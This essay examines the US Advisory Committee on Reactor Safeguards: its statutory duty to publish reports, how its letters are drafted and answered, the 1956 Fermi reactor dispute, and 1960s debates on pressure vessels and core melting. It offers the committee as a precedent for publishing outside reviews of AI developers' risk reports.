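# The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as a Precedent for Published Safety Advice

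## What the committee does and who answers it

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a panel of up to 15 part-time experts who advise the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors. The NRC's commissioners can license a proposed reactor even if the committee concludes that it is unsafe, but they cannot keep the committee's reasons secret. In 1957, after a fight over an unpublished warning about a reactor in Michigan, Congress required the committee to review power reactor applications and made its reports public.

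At the NRC, "the Commission" means the commissioners, who decide, and "the staff" means the agency's employees, who evaluate applications and write most of the replies to the committee. The distinction matters because the committee reports to the Commission but mostly criticises the staff's work.

Outside assessors who review AI developers' risk reports (documents in which a developer makes its case about how much catastrophic risk its models pose) also give advice but cannot block a decision. No comparable statute makes their reviews public.

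### Reactors and licences

A power reactor makes heat in its core, an assembly of nuclear fuel in which a chain reaction splits atoms. A coolant flows through the core and carries the heat away to make steam and then electricity. Commercial plants now running in the United States use water as the coolant, while many newer designs use sodium, helium or molten salt. The containment, typically a heavy steel and concrete shell around the reactor, should hold radioactive material in even if the equipment inside it fails.

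The ACRS (2024) guidance for its own members starts from the same idea, that the principal safety function of a design is to limit the release of radioactive material. Two other functions support it: removing heat and controlling reactivity, which is roughly the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die away. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay inside it. A core that loses its coolant can therefore melt after the reactor has shut down, and much of the committee's history concerns that possibility.

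Licensing traditionally takes two steps. A construction permit lets a company build a plant, based on a preliminary safety analysis that leaves much of the detail for later. To run the plant, the company must submit a final analysis and obtain an operating licence. The NRC has since added other routes. An early site permit approves a location, a design certification approves a standard design that later applicants can reuse, and a combined licence covers construction and operation together.

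The two-step route gives the committee an option between yes and no: it can support a construction permit and list what the applicant still has to settle before operation. It did this with Kairos Power's Hermes and Hermes 2 reactors, which received construction permits in 2023 and 2024. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, recount that the committee recommended issuing both permits with no change to the staff's evaluation, while noting novel features of the design for the operating stage. (Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC, and the three are broadly sympathetic to the committee.)

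### Sections 29 and 182b

Section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified in the U.S. Code section *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, is one of two passages that define the committee's job. It establishes a committee of at most 15 members, whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms. The members review safety studies and licence applications referred to them, advise the Commission on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards, and do whatever else the Commission asks.

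Section 182b, part of the U.S. Code's *License applications* section, requires the committee to review every application for a construction permit or operating licence for a commercial power reactor, a testing facility, or certain reactors meant for industrial or commercial research and development. The committee reviews other applications, including those to amend an existing permit or licence, only when the Commission refers them. After each review it must submit a report, which becomes part of the application's record and is available to the public "except to the extent that security classification prevents disclosure".

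That clause creates the duty to publish, which applies whether the report is favourable or damning. The only exception is for classified information (national security secrets). It covers only the classified parts of a report, so the rest must still be published. Section 182b has no exception for trade secrets, so the committee keeps them out of its letters. The NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985) gathered more than 1,000 reports from 1957 to 1984, leaving out those that contained classified or other controlled information.

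Under section 182c of the Act, the Commission may not issue a commercial power licence until it has notified whichever agency regulates the local electricity rates and advertised the application for four consecutive weeks. Section 182b places no such condition on the Commission when the committee's report is unfavourable.

The committee's workload is also wider than the list in section 182b. Under NRC regulations, it receives applications for early site permits, design certifications, combined licences and renewals of operating licences. Bowen and colleagues describe the referral of design certifications as statutory, but it comes from a regulation, 10 CFR 52.53. This matters because the Commission can rewrite its own regulations, whereas only Congress can shorten the list in section 182b.

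Many letters deal with draft rules, guidance to industry, or the NRC's research programme rather than an application, so the publication clause in section 182b does not cover them. They are public because of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a general law about federal advisory panels, and the ACRS's *Bylaws* (2026), which require the committee to make all its reports public unless a law restricts them. These letters appear on the NRC's website like the others, but the legal basis for publishing them is weaker.

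### Who the members are, and who pays them

Members come from fields such as nuclear engineering, risk assessment, metallurgy, plant operations and digital control systems. They are "special government employees", a federal category for part-time experts, which limits them to 130 workdays in any 365-day period, according to Bowen and colleagues. The NRC's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment*, published in the Federal Register in May 2026, asks for people who can give about 100 days a year. The government pays members by the day and covers their travel. In the 2023 fiscal year, when the committee had 12 members, this averaged about $70,000 each.

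The Commission chooses its own advisers and continues to influence the committee after appointing them. The committee's support staff are NRC employees. Its charter, which the Commission renews every two years, provides for a "designated federal officer", a government employee whom the NRC's chair or a delegate names. This officer must approve every meeting and agenda and attend throughout, and can adjourn a meeting when the public interest calls for it.

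The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page describes the committee as independent of the NRC staff. That seems right, since the members do not work for the engineers whose evaluations they criticise. They are less independent of the Commission, and what independence they have rests on a few protections. The Commission cannot abolish the committee, because Congress created it. The members elect their own chairman by secret ballot for a one-year term. They also debate and edit their letters in public, so a commissioner who wanted softer wording would have to seek it in front of an audience.

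The bylaws also bar members from reviewing work they did themselves outside the committee. A member with a conflict of interest may supply facts and correct misunderstandings, but normally must not offer opinions on the matter or vote on the letter. The letter should record the recusal.

### The path of a letter

The staff have often spent a year or more on an application before the committee takes it up. They check the application against the regulations and set out their findings in a draft safety evaluation report. Under an agreement between the staff and the committee's office, members should receive each draft at least four weeks before the first meeting on it.

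A subcommittee, which needs only two members, holds that first meeting. The applicant presents its design, the staff present their draft, and the members ask questions. According to Bowen and colleagues, the staff mainly check compliance, requirement by requirement, while the committee works from the top down and looks for the few issues on which the safety of the whole plant depends. A subcommittee cannot take a position for the committee; it can only do preparatory work and recommend whether the full committee should write a letter.

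If the answer is yes, one member writes a draft. The applicant or the staff may see it before the full committee meets, to mark factual errors and proprietary information (in practice, commercial secrets). The bylaws exclude comments on the substance. The full committee meets about ten times a year. At the meeting, the lead author reads the draft aloud into the record, the other members raise their major objections, and the committee edits the text line by line on a screen. The members sometimes take informal votes on phrasing to keep things moving. The document usually runs to between 200 and 350 lines, and the ACRS guidance calls the process "time consuming and arduous". Major decisions need a majority of the current membership, not just of those present.

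The committee sends routine letters to the executive director for operations, who heads the staff. It sends letters that carry more regulatory weight and involve its statutory obligations to the chair of the Commission; these are the letter reports proper. In either case, under the bylaws, the committee as a body "speaks only through its final letter reports".

The Grand Gulf site, on the Mississippi River, is a small example of what happens after the committee gives its advice. Of the six sites for new reactors that have received early site permits since 2000, it is the only one for which the committee recommended that the staff take action. The committee wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from transport accidents on the river. The staff asked the applicant for more information and analysis and documented the result in the final safety evaluation report,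 which came out 3.7 months after the committee's letter. Neither the committee nor the staff was overruled, and the public record contains both the committee's question and the staff's response.

When the committee recommends action on an application, the staff explain in a published response what they will change or why they think no change is warranted. If the two sides still disagree, the Commission decides. Hearings follow the final safety evaluation and a separate environmental review, and the Commission may then issue the permit or licence.

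The NRC's commissioners told the committee and the staff in a memorandum to coordinate their schedules, so that commissioners would have the committee's views while deliberating on staff papers. The same memorandum set the committee a deadline of 31 May 2014 on one subject. The commissioners also meet the committee face to face. The Commission's secretary, Safford (2026), recorded in *Staff Requirements* that one such public meeting, on 5 June 2026, produced no requirements for staff action.

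### Dissent and closed doors

Members write each letter together, and the editing pushes them towards consensus. A member who still disagrees should first try to persuade the others. If that fails, the member can write additional comments. The committee's staff circulate these so that other members can endorse them, then attach them to the letter. Readers therefore see the dissent, and the names of the members who share it, alongside the majority view.

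When the committee decides that a matter does not warrant a letter, a member who thinks it has left a safety concern unaddressed may write personally to the Commission or the staff. The member may not use committee resources for the technical content or present the letter as committee advice. Members may also publicly disagree with a committee position, but they may not reinterpret it.

Bowen and colleagues report that over four recent fiscal years, 54.9 percent of the committee's meetings were fully open to the public, 38.4 percent were partly closed, and 6.7 percent were fully closed. The partly closed meetings typically began with an open session, followed by a closed one for proprietary material. Designers of new reactors regard much of their data as proprietary, so an outsider following a review of a new design should expect to miss some of the technical evidence but still get the conclusions.

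The 2026 bylaws also allow members or a subcommittee to meet the staff in closed "engagements", where they may discuss matters on which the agency has not yet made a decision. The percentages come from earlier years, so they would overstate the committee's current openness if such engagements were frequent. The full committee must still prepare the letter in public session unless an exemption from the open-meeting rules applies.

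The committee's meetings may now matter more to the public than they used to. Commissioner Crowell voted to approve the committee's new charter in November 2024. In *Renewal of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Charter*, he noted that the Commission had recently decided to conduct its mandatory hearings using written materials, which he said made the committee's meetings an "even more relevant window" on new reactor projects.

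### What obliges the staff to reply

The law that requires the committee to publish its advice does not require the NRC to answer it. Neither section 29 nor section 182b mentions a reply.

The clearest duty to respond to the committee is in the NRC's own regulations. Under 10 CFR 2.809, in the *Rulemaking* subpart, when the committee recommends that the Commission start writing a regulation on some subject, the Commission must respond in writing within 90 days and state whether it intends to implement, study or defer the recommendation. If it refuses or defers, it must give reasons. The NRC must then put both the recommendation and the response on its website. This provision dates from 1981 and was still in force in August 2026. The duty is strong but narrow, and doesn't cover a recommendation about, for example, the valves in a particular reactor.

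In October 2009 the staff's executive director and the executive director of the committee's office also agreed a memorandum of understanding on how their organisations would deal with each other. The provisions that the committee's documents cite concern scheduling and access to drafts. The memorandum has modest force, judging by an exchange five years later. Hackett (2014), in *ACRS Review of Interim Staff Guidance*, complained on the committee's behalf that the staff had been issuing guidance without giving the committee a timely chance to review it, so the staff considered comments from industry but none from the committee. Satorius (2014), in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Review of Interim Staff Guidance*, replied for the staff seven weeks later and promised to re-emphasise the memorandum to the offices concerned.

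For letters about particular reactors, then, the reply appears to rest on custom, though the custom is well established. The committee's guidance tells members that "the NRC will formally respond to each letter", and the agency processes the replies like any other assignment. In one internal ticket, headed NRC's *Proposed Rulemaking on Station Blackout Mitigation Strategies* (2013), the agency assigns an office to draft a response for the executive director's signature, with a due date and copies to the Commission. The staff usually answer even when the committee has written to the Commission instead of to them. In 2007 the committee sent the Commission a report on research planning on 16 May, and the executive director replied on 13 June. *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Report* (Nourbakhsh, 2007), a memorandum from the committee's own engineers, then critiqued the reply.

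The staff reply to the committee's letters by default, so when members don't need a reply, they say so in the letter to save the agency effort. The NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* index lists 28 entries, 20 of them with the date of a reply. Those replies took between 14 and 41 days, with a median of 31. Two entries are marked "No Response Required", and the remaining six have a blank where the reply should be, without explanation. Most of the six concern staff evaluations of technical reports from reactor and fuel vendors, which are routine, so the best guess is that the committee had not asked for anything. Still, someone relying on the index alone could not tell whether a reply was waived or missing.

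The exchange can continue after the staff replies. On 9 August 2010 the committee reported on how the NRC should close out design details that the agency had left open when certifying new reactors. The staff responded on 7 October. The committee wrote back on 9 November in *Response to the October 7, 2010, EDO Letter* (Abdel-Khalik, 2010), and the staff's tracking sheet gave 10 December as the due date for a further answer. No statute required the staff to answer either the report or the letter, and the NRC could end the practice without asking Congress.

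## Unpublished advice and the Fermi reactor, 1947 to 1957

The committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975. For its first ten years, the committee did not have to publish its advice, and the AEC did not have to respond to it. The AEC's five commissioners ("the Commission" in this period) could license a reactor despite a warning from their own reactor experts. The committee still had a good deal of influence, but nobody outside the agency could tell when the Commission had set its advice aside.

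### Teller's committee and its distance rule

The AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. The government owned every American reactor then, so the committee was reviewing the AEC's own reactors. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) wrote *Controlling the Atom* as the NRC's historians, though they are hard on the AEC in places. They report that the designers of each reactor had to imagine the worst accident it could suffer and add equipment to prevent it. The committee then tried to think of something worse. If the members found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the safety analysis inadequate.

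Teller reasoned that most industries learn from their accidents, but a single reactor accident could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper". His friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". The first engineer on the committee thought safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory, but there was hardly any experience at the time, and he resigned after one meeting.

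By 1948 the committee had also worked out how far a reactor should stand from the public. It assumed that the reactor had no containment and that an accident released half of its fission products in a cloud. It also assumed that someone at the edge of the controlled area would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose of radiation. Allowing for weather and evacuation time, the members arrived at a rule of thumb for the radius of that area:

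R = 0.01 × √P

Here R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A small reactor that produces 10 megawatts of heat, or 10,000 kilowatts, needs a radius of one mile, because the square root of 10,000 is 100. A large plant with an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3,000,000 kilowatts. The square root of 3,000,000 is about 1,732, which gives a radius of about 17 miles. The area inside the circle is proportional to the power, so it grows from about 3 square miles for the small reactor to about 940 for the large one.

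Utilities wanted their plants near their customers to save on transmission, and none would clear 940 square miles next to a city. Containment allowed a reactor to be built on less land. General Electric's designers enclosed a submarine test reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany and its neighbours, in a large steel shell. A research reactor near Chicago and the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania followed. After that, every American power reactor design provided for containment, apart from a few remote experimental reactors and some gas-cooled ones. The idea seems to have come from the engineers, not the committee, but the committee's rule showed how much land a reactor would need without containment.

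In 1955 William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel, told Congress that the agency's safety record owed much to the committee's strict criteria. Mitchell was not a neutral witness, but the AEC had been referring all its reactor safety questions to the committee. It had no full-time staff for evaluating reactor hazards until April of that year, so it had little choice but to rely on the committee's judgement. But the commissioners did not ask the committee how to weigh safety against the progress of the reactor programme, because they thought they had no right to delegate that decision.

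According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the AEC merged Teller's group with a second committee, on reactor siting, in July 1953 and named the new body the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A year later Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and the committee began to review reactors that people outside the AEC wanted to build near cities.

### The Fermi application

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Walker Cisler of the Detroit Edison utility, applied for a permit to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on the shore of Lake Erie. The consortium named the reactor after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Monroe, a city of 20,000, was about seven miles away, and Detroit and Toledo were each about 30 miles away. The site covered 900 acres, or 1.4 square miles. The committee eventually approved operation at up to 200 megawatts of heat,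 for which Teller's rule would have called for a radius of 4.5 miles and an area of 63 square miles. The company relied on a gastight steel containment building to compensate for the smaller site.

The reactor was a fast breeder. Most reactors use water or another material to slow down the neutrons that split atoms, but a fast reactor does not. A breeder uses spare neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, making at least as much new fuel as it burns. The coolant was liquid sodium, which carries heat very well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

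The AEC had run one small experimental breeder, EBR-I, in Idaho. A stable reactor has a negative temperature coefficient, meaning that reactivity falls as the core heats up, which damps any surge in power. Under some conditions EBR-I had a positive one, so heating the core raised the power further. On 29 November 1955, during an experiment on this problem, the operator began shutting the reactor down by the slower of two methods, and part of the core melted. The episode lasted about two seconds. The scientists later attributed the surge to fuel rods bowing in the heat.

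The committee met to consider the Fermi application on 3 June 1956. Three days later its chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the AEC's general manager that the committee knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at the site. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could run the reactor there without endangering the public. It also doubted that experiments would provide this information before the company wanted to start operating, in 1959 or 1960.

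The members said they would need to see a clear demonstration that the new reactor could not have a positive coefficient as large as EBR-I's. They also wanted theory and experiments on core melting, in particular on whether falling pieces of a damaged core could come together, restart the chain reaction and break open the containment. Finally, they wanted the AEC to push ahead with a larger experimental breeder, EBR-II, and to turn it into a true prototype of the Fermi reactor if the other work on containment was impossible or left doubts.

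The letter was unanimous, but it concealed a disagreement over how likely the experiments were to provide the assurance the members wanted. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on the project, told the AEC staff on 21 June that the letter was a compromise that leaned towards the more cautious majority. He put his own confidence in the experiments at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues as low as 50. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed.

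In a follow-up letter, Brooks said he did not know whether the AEC should issue the permit. He thought the committee's duty was to take the most conservative view of the danger and leave the Commission "to decide what probability of an accident they are willing to accept". He wrote again to add an argument he felt the meeting had neglected. He said that new technologies always surprise their designers, and that many of the surprises are "matters of apparently trivial detail". Experiments can answer the questions people have thought to ask, he argued, but the main use of a prototype is to reveal questions they haven't thought of.

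### Who was allowed to read the letter

Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, gave the company a copy in mid-June. People who lived near the site had no access to it until a dispute arose in Washington.

On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, defended the pace of private reactor building before a House appropriations subcommittee. He mentioned that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the Commission had not yet decided whether to issue the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions into the subcommittee's record. He said he wanted to recover research money that the subcommittee had cut, and the committee's doubts were good evidence that the AEC needed it. But he also went that day to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the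 AEC for Congress. Anderson later wrote that Murray expected the AEC to ignore the warning and grant the permit.

Anderson demanded the letter on 9 July. The commissioners sent it four days later and asked the Joint Committee to keep it "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee's staff director immediately returned it because Anderson would not accept it on those terms. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for a copy, and the AEC refused. The commissioners argued that disclosing advice while they were still considering it would damage their advisers' independence.

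That argument is respectable, but it is hard to reconcile with the applicant already having the letter. Price later explained that he had thought the commissioners knew this. They appear to have found out only in the autumn, after three labour unions accused the AEC of suppressing the report. In October the commissioners released it and told the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality "was a mistake".

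### The vote for a conditional permit

In July the company had amended its application to promise many of the experiments the committee wanted. Price's staff agreed with the committee about what was still unknown, but were more hopeful that the company could find it out in time. They recommended a construction permit, on the understanding that the company would have to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor.

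The Commission voted on 2 August 1956. (Mazuzan and Walker give "Thursday, 1 August", but that Thursday was the 2nd, as Bowen and colleagues have it.) Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its view since June. McCullough said it had not, and Murray voted no. Strauss and two others voted yes, and the fifth commissioner was ill. Harold Vance, one of the majority, conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting would delay an important programme. Because the press had already raised the safety question, he wanted the word "conditional" in both the permit and the press release. Murray asked that the press release mention the split vote, and his colleagues refused.

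Murray and Anderson more or less described this as the Commission overruling its experts. McCullough disagreed. He wrote to the other members a week later that "the Commission has not gone against the advice of the Committee", because the AEC clearly meant to tie the project to its own fast-reactor research. His opinion should be discounted somewhat, because that same summer he joined the AEC's staff as Price's deputy for reactor hazards while continuing to chair the committee, an arrangement that bothered some of its members. But he had a point, since the committee had never told the AEC to refuse the permit, and the AEC did take up much of the research the committee had asked for. However, the AEC would not wait for the results before letting the company build.

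The leak does not seem to have changed the decision. The company knew of the committee's objections independently of it, and three commissioners voted for the permit after the conclusions became public. But the leak affected how the AEC described the permit and gave opponents material to use against the permit.

### The unions' challenge

On 31 August three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo, among them the United Automobile Workers, asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a public hearing. Their motives were mixed, because they supported nuclear power in general but also wanted the government, not private utilities, to lead its development. The AEC granted the hearing but let construction continue.

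The hearing ran from January to August 1957, produced nearly 4,000 pages of transcript, and was the first time experts had publicly discussed the safety of fast reactors at any length. In December 1956 Price had told AEC employees not to testify voluntarily except for the agency, and had warned its consultants that appearing might break conflict-of-interest laws. The AEC later limited the warning to consultants testifying about matters they had worked on for it, but the change came too late to help the unions. No nuclear expert testified voluntarily for them, so their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, relied on cross-examining members of the committee. McCullough, Brooks and two others stood by the June letter but noted that research had since progressed.

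The commissioners upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal, holding that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. The AEC and the company appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled for them seven to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

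The majority held that the AEC could put off its definitive safety finding until the operating licence. The AEC still had to make some finding about safe operation before construction, but it could be less certain at that stage. Justice William Brennan reasoned that reactors were changing fast and that engineers might solve existing problems while building the plant. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought that once a company had spent millions of dollars, the licensing process would favour it. The unions had made the same argument for years. The Court did not consider whether the Fermi reactor was safe, and it left the committee's technical questions for the AEC to settle at the operating stage.

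### The fuel melting of 1966

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) addresses the request to run the reactor at very low power, up to one megawatt of heat. The committee approved operation at up to 200 megawatts in November 1964, according to its later letter, which the NRC has published.

On 5 October 1966, with the reactor at about 30 percent of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. According to Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, a piece of zirconium had broken loose below the core and blocked 97 percent of their coolant flow. In June and August, workers had noticed abnormally hot sodium leaving some assemblies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, and Touran notes that the operators already suspected a blockage when they brought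 the reactor up to power that day.

The zirconium was itself a safety feature, which the builders had added in 1959 to protect against a core meltdown if the reactor lost all its coolant flow. Engineers later decided that a complete loss of flow was impossible and did not replace the missing pieces.

The 1966 accident was, in a broad sense, the hazard that the committee had named ten years earlier, since its 1956 letter was largely about melting fuel. But the committee had been asking whether the reactor's own physics might cause a runaway, as in EBR-I, and whether a melted core might reassemble and burst the containment. In 1966 the fuel melted because a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant flow. The accident doesn't show that the committee's specific predictions were right, because a reactor that met all the committee's demands on temperature coefficients could still have had a blocked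 inlet.

The accident fits Brooks's additional letter better, because that letter warned about trivial details. But Brooks predicted surprises only in general terms, which is a safe prediction about any new machine, and a prototype would have exposed this one only if it had the same liner. In December 1969, more than three years after the melting, the committee reviewed the company's repairs and its plans to restart the reactor.

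### The argument over candour

Anderson had promised an inquiry as soon as the AEC issued the permit. His staff asked, among other things, whether the AEC should have to publish the committee's reports.

The AEC's main objection was that experts would write less frankly for the public. Price also thought the reports would be of little use to ordinary readers because they were "written by technical men for the use of technical men". Commissioner Willard Libby worried that good people would leave if their individual positions became known. According to Bowen and colleagues, Hubert Yount of the insurer Liberty Mutual supported the aims of Anderson's bill but also feared that experts might refuse to serve if their reports became matters of public controversy.

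In November 1956 McCullough telephoned the Advisory Committee's members about a request from the Joint Committee for their reports on two other reactors. They agreed to hand over the reports, but most did not want to do so routinely. This is probably the best evidence for the AEC's position, since the dispute was about the members' candour.

David Toll, the lawyer who wrote the Joint Committee's staff study in 1957, rejected the objection. He thought it unreasonable to assume that the advisory committee would change the substance of its findings merely because the public would read them. People could also use published reports to cross-examine witnesses at a hearing, as Sigal was then doing with the June letter. Vance had already argued inside the AEC that laypeople could not assess the science and cared more about what the advisory committee thought. If the AEC withheld the reports, he said,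 laypeople would have to take the agency's word for everything.

Neither side had much evidence, but at the Fermi hearing four members publicly defended the letter under questioning from a hostile lawyer. That counts somewhat against the AEC's fear, though defending a blunt letter is easier than writing one knowing that a company, a governor and several unions will read it. The Fermi letter also suggests that secrecy did not guarantee full candour on paper, since the committee wrote it for the AEC alone and still negotiated a compromise text. The members' confidence actually ranged from 50 to 95 percent, but this came out only when Brooks talked to the staff afterwards, in a conversation that would have stayed private even under a duty to publish the letter.

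Industry mostly sided with Anderson. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, favoured publishing the reports, though he wanted Congress to think carefully about how the committee's role differed from the staff's. Published reports might criticise manufacturers, but the industry needed insurance and public confidence, and both were easier to get with an expert committee vouching for its reactors. The American Public Power Association, which represented publicly owned utilities, said that people living near a proposed reactor needed disinterested expert advice to judge the project for themselves, and it called the AEC's secrecy a "paternalistic philosophy".

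### What else the 1957 law changed

The AEC never accepted any of this, but it gave way because it wanted Congress to provide government cover for reactor accidents. Private insurers would cover only part of the damage from a major accident, and manufacturers were refusing to take on the rest. In March 1957, McCune told the Joint Committee that General Electric would stop work on a large plant near Chicago unless Congress provided the cover. An AEC study that reached Congress that month estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill up to 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion in property damage, though it described such accidents as exceedingly unlikely.

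Anderson persuaded his colleagues to put his licensing reforms into the bill that provided the cover. The AEC's general manager repeated his objections but then recommended accepting the whole package, which the commissioners did. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957 as Public Law 85-256, better known as the Price-Anderson Act.

Representative Chet Holifield, who objected to the bill mainly because it subsidised the industry, proposed that an adverse report from the committee should bar the AEC from issuing a licence. He said this would give the committee "some teeth". The House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment, so legislators deliberately left the committee's advice public but non-binding.

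Publication was one of several changes the law made at once. The law gave the committee a statutory basis and required it to review power reactor applications, whereas the AEC had previously decided what to send it. The AEC interpreted this requirement as covering every licence amendment until Congress relaxed the rule in 1962. The law also required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application, with at least 30 days' notice, even if no one had requested one. Finally, it committed the government to pay up to $500 million in damages after an accident, on top of private insurance, which made companies more willing to build reactors.

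The AEC had also begun to open up before the law passed. From December 1956 it published its staff's analysis of an application along with notice that it intended to issue a permit, so that people could ask for a hearing before it did. If the AEC took the committee more seriously after 1957, publication of the committee's advice wasn't necessarily the reason, because the hearings, the committee's new legal standing or the AEC's embarrassment over Fermi might also explain it. There are also few earlier cases for comparison. Before the Fermi permit the AEC had issued only two permits for private power reactors, both for water-cooled designs that its experts understood much better.

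## Pressure vessels and core melting, 1959 to 1973

Within two years of the 1957 law, the committee was changing reactor designs. In October 1958 it considered a small reactor for the municipal power plant in Piqua, Ohio, which would use a flammable organic liquid where most American reactors used water. The committee's *Proposed Nuclear Power Reactor for the City of Piqua, Ohio* (1958) called the site unsuitable because the plant stood in an urban area with no exclusion zone (land around a reactor that the operator keeps clear of residents), and the local weather and water conditions were bad for dispersing radioactive material safely.

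In November, the city and its contractor, Atomics International, proposed a new site about a quarter of a mile from the built-up area and offered better containment. In a May 1959 letter under the same title, the committee accepted the site on condition that the company build the containment it had described, keep its leakage low and design this unfamiliar type of reactor adequately. In another letter under that title in July, the committee said it expected the company to meet both containment conditions, and it supported construction. Bowen and colleagues cite Piqua as a case where the committee improved a design, which seems fair, although the applicant apparently offered the stronger containment itself to save the project after the committee rejected its first site.

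Bowen and colleagues' next example is Connecticut Yankee, a much larger water-cooled plant. In 1963 the committee noted, in a letter the NRC has published, that the site did not meet the AEC's distance criteria, so the plant would have to rely on engineered safeguards. The following year it raised the possibility of control rod ejection. The control rods in such a reactor pass through housings attached to the pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the core and its coolant. If a housing broke, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the rod out of the core. The chain reaction would then surge and might damage the fuel before the operators could respond. One remedy is to limit how much any single rod suppresses the chain reaction. Bowen and colleagues say the review led to design changes in large water-cooled reactors generally, but they give this only one sentence, so it is hard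 to judge how much credit the committee deserves.

Engineers could fix the problem at Piqua and Connecticut Yankee. In 1965 the committee began to worry about an accident that might breach the containment of any large water-cooled reactor, and nobody had a design that would reliably prevent this.

### Barriers that could fail together

A reactor has several barriers between its radioactive material and the public. Metal tubes called cladding enclose the fuel, the pressure vessel encloses the core, and the containment encloses the vessel. Until the mid-1960s, reactor experts generally assumed that the containment would hold even if everything inside it failed.

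The assumption greatly affects the calculated risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a core has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting each year and that a containment has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both each year is 1 in 1,000,000. But if a melting core always breaks the containment, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times greater.

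*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes two ways this could happen. (Walker wrote it as the NRC's historian, with full access to its records and, he says, complete independence.) The more sudden was a burst pressure vessel, which could send the vessel's lid or its bolts through the containment wall. A large crack in the vessel could also drain the coolant and disable the safety systems. Designers had not planned for such a failure because they did not think it could happen.

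They had some grounds for confidence, since large pressure vessels had an excellent record in other industries and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a code for nuclear ones in 1963. But Rogers McCullough, by then a former chairman of the committee, pointed out in April 1965 that the good record depended partly on regular inspections, which reactor vessels weren't getting. Radiation was another uncertainty. Below a certain temperature, steel cracks suddenly instead of stretching, and neutron bombardment raises that temperature over the life of the vessel. The committee had already written in *Nuclear Reactor System Mechanical Design* (1961) that reactor vessels and pipes needed to be far better than ordinary commercial ones.

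A melted core threatened the containment more slowly. If a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling failed, decay heat would melt the fuel, which could melt through the vessel and the concrete floor of the containment into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would move downward, as if toward China. The molten fuel might also cause a chemical explosion, or a steam explosion if it met water. Larger reactors produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion.

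David Okrent, a nuclear physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, did more than most members to press these questions and later wrote a history of them. Jordan (1983), in *Book Reviews*, reports that Okrent searched minutes and letters for when experts realised that a full core melt in a large reactor would also mean losing the containment. At a meeting in November 1965 they still treated core melting and containment failure as independent. By June 1966 a subcommittee was discussing what a large mass of molten fuel would do to the containment.

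Okrent had sat on the committee for about 20 years and chaired it in 1966, so he was hardly a neutral historian. He based the book on official minutes and limited his interpretation of the committee's past actions. Jordan, a retired Oak Ridge official who admired the book, wanted more about the arguments and about Okrent's frustration with the AEC. The book is probably a better guide to what the committee knew, and when, than to why members gave way. It condenses Okrent's huge manuscript, *On History of Evolution of LWR Safety in US* (an LWR, or light-water reactor, is cooled by ordinary water). Lochbaum (2014), in *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference*, recalls searching several documents to learn why emergency cooling systems had changed, and finding the answer only in Okrent's manuscript.

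### The 1965 letter on pressure vessels

The matter became urgent when Commonwealth Edison applied to build a second reactor at Dresden, about 40 miles from Chicago. The reactor would produce 715 megawatts of electricity, considerably more than any plant the AEC had licensed, and several committee members thought it might become a prototype for reactors in cities. Okrent asked General Electric, which would build it, what would happen if the vessel ruptured. According to Walker, a company representative said that the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

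The members could not agree on whether a complete break was credible. They decided to support Dresden 2, because its site was fairly remote, and to write separately to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, about vessels in general. In a carefully worded letter, the ACRS's *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), dated 24 November, they agreed with the industry that a sudden failure that breached the containment was very unlikely, and they saw no undue hazard to the public.

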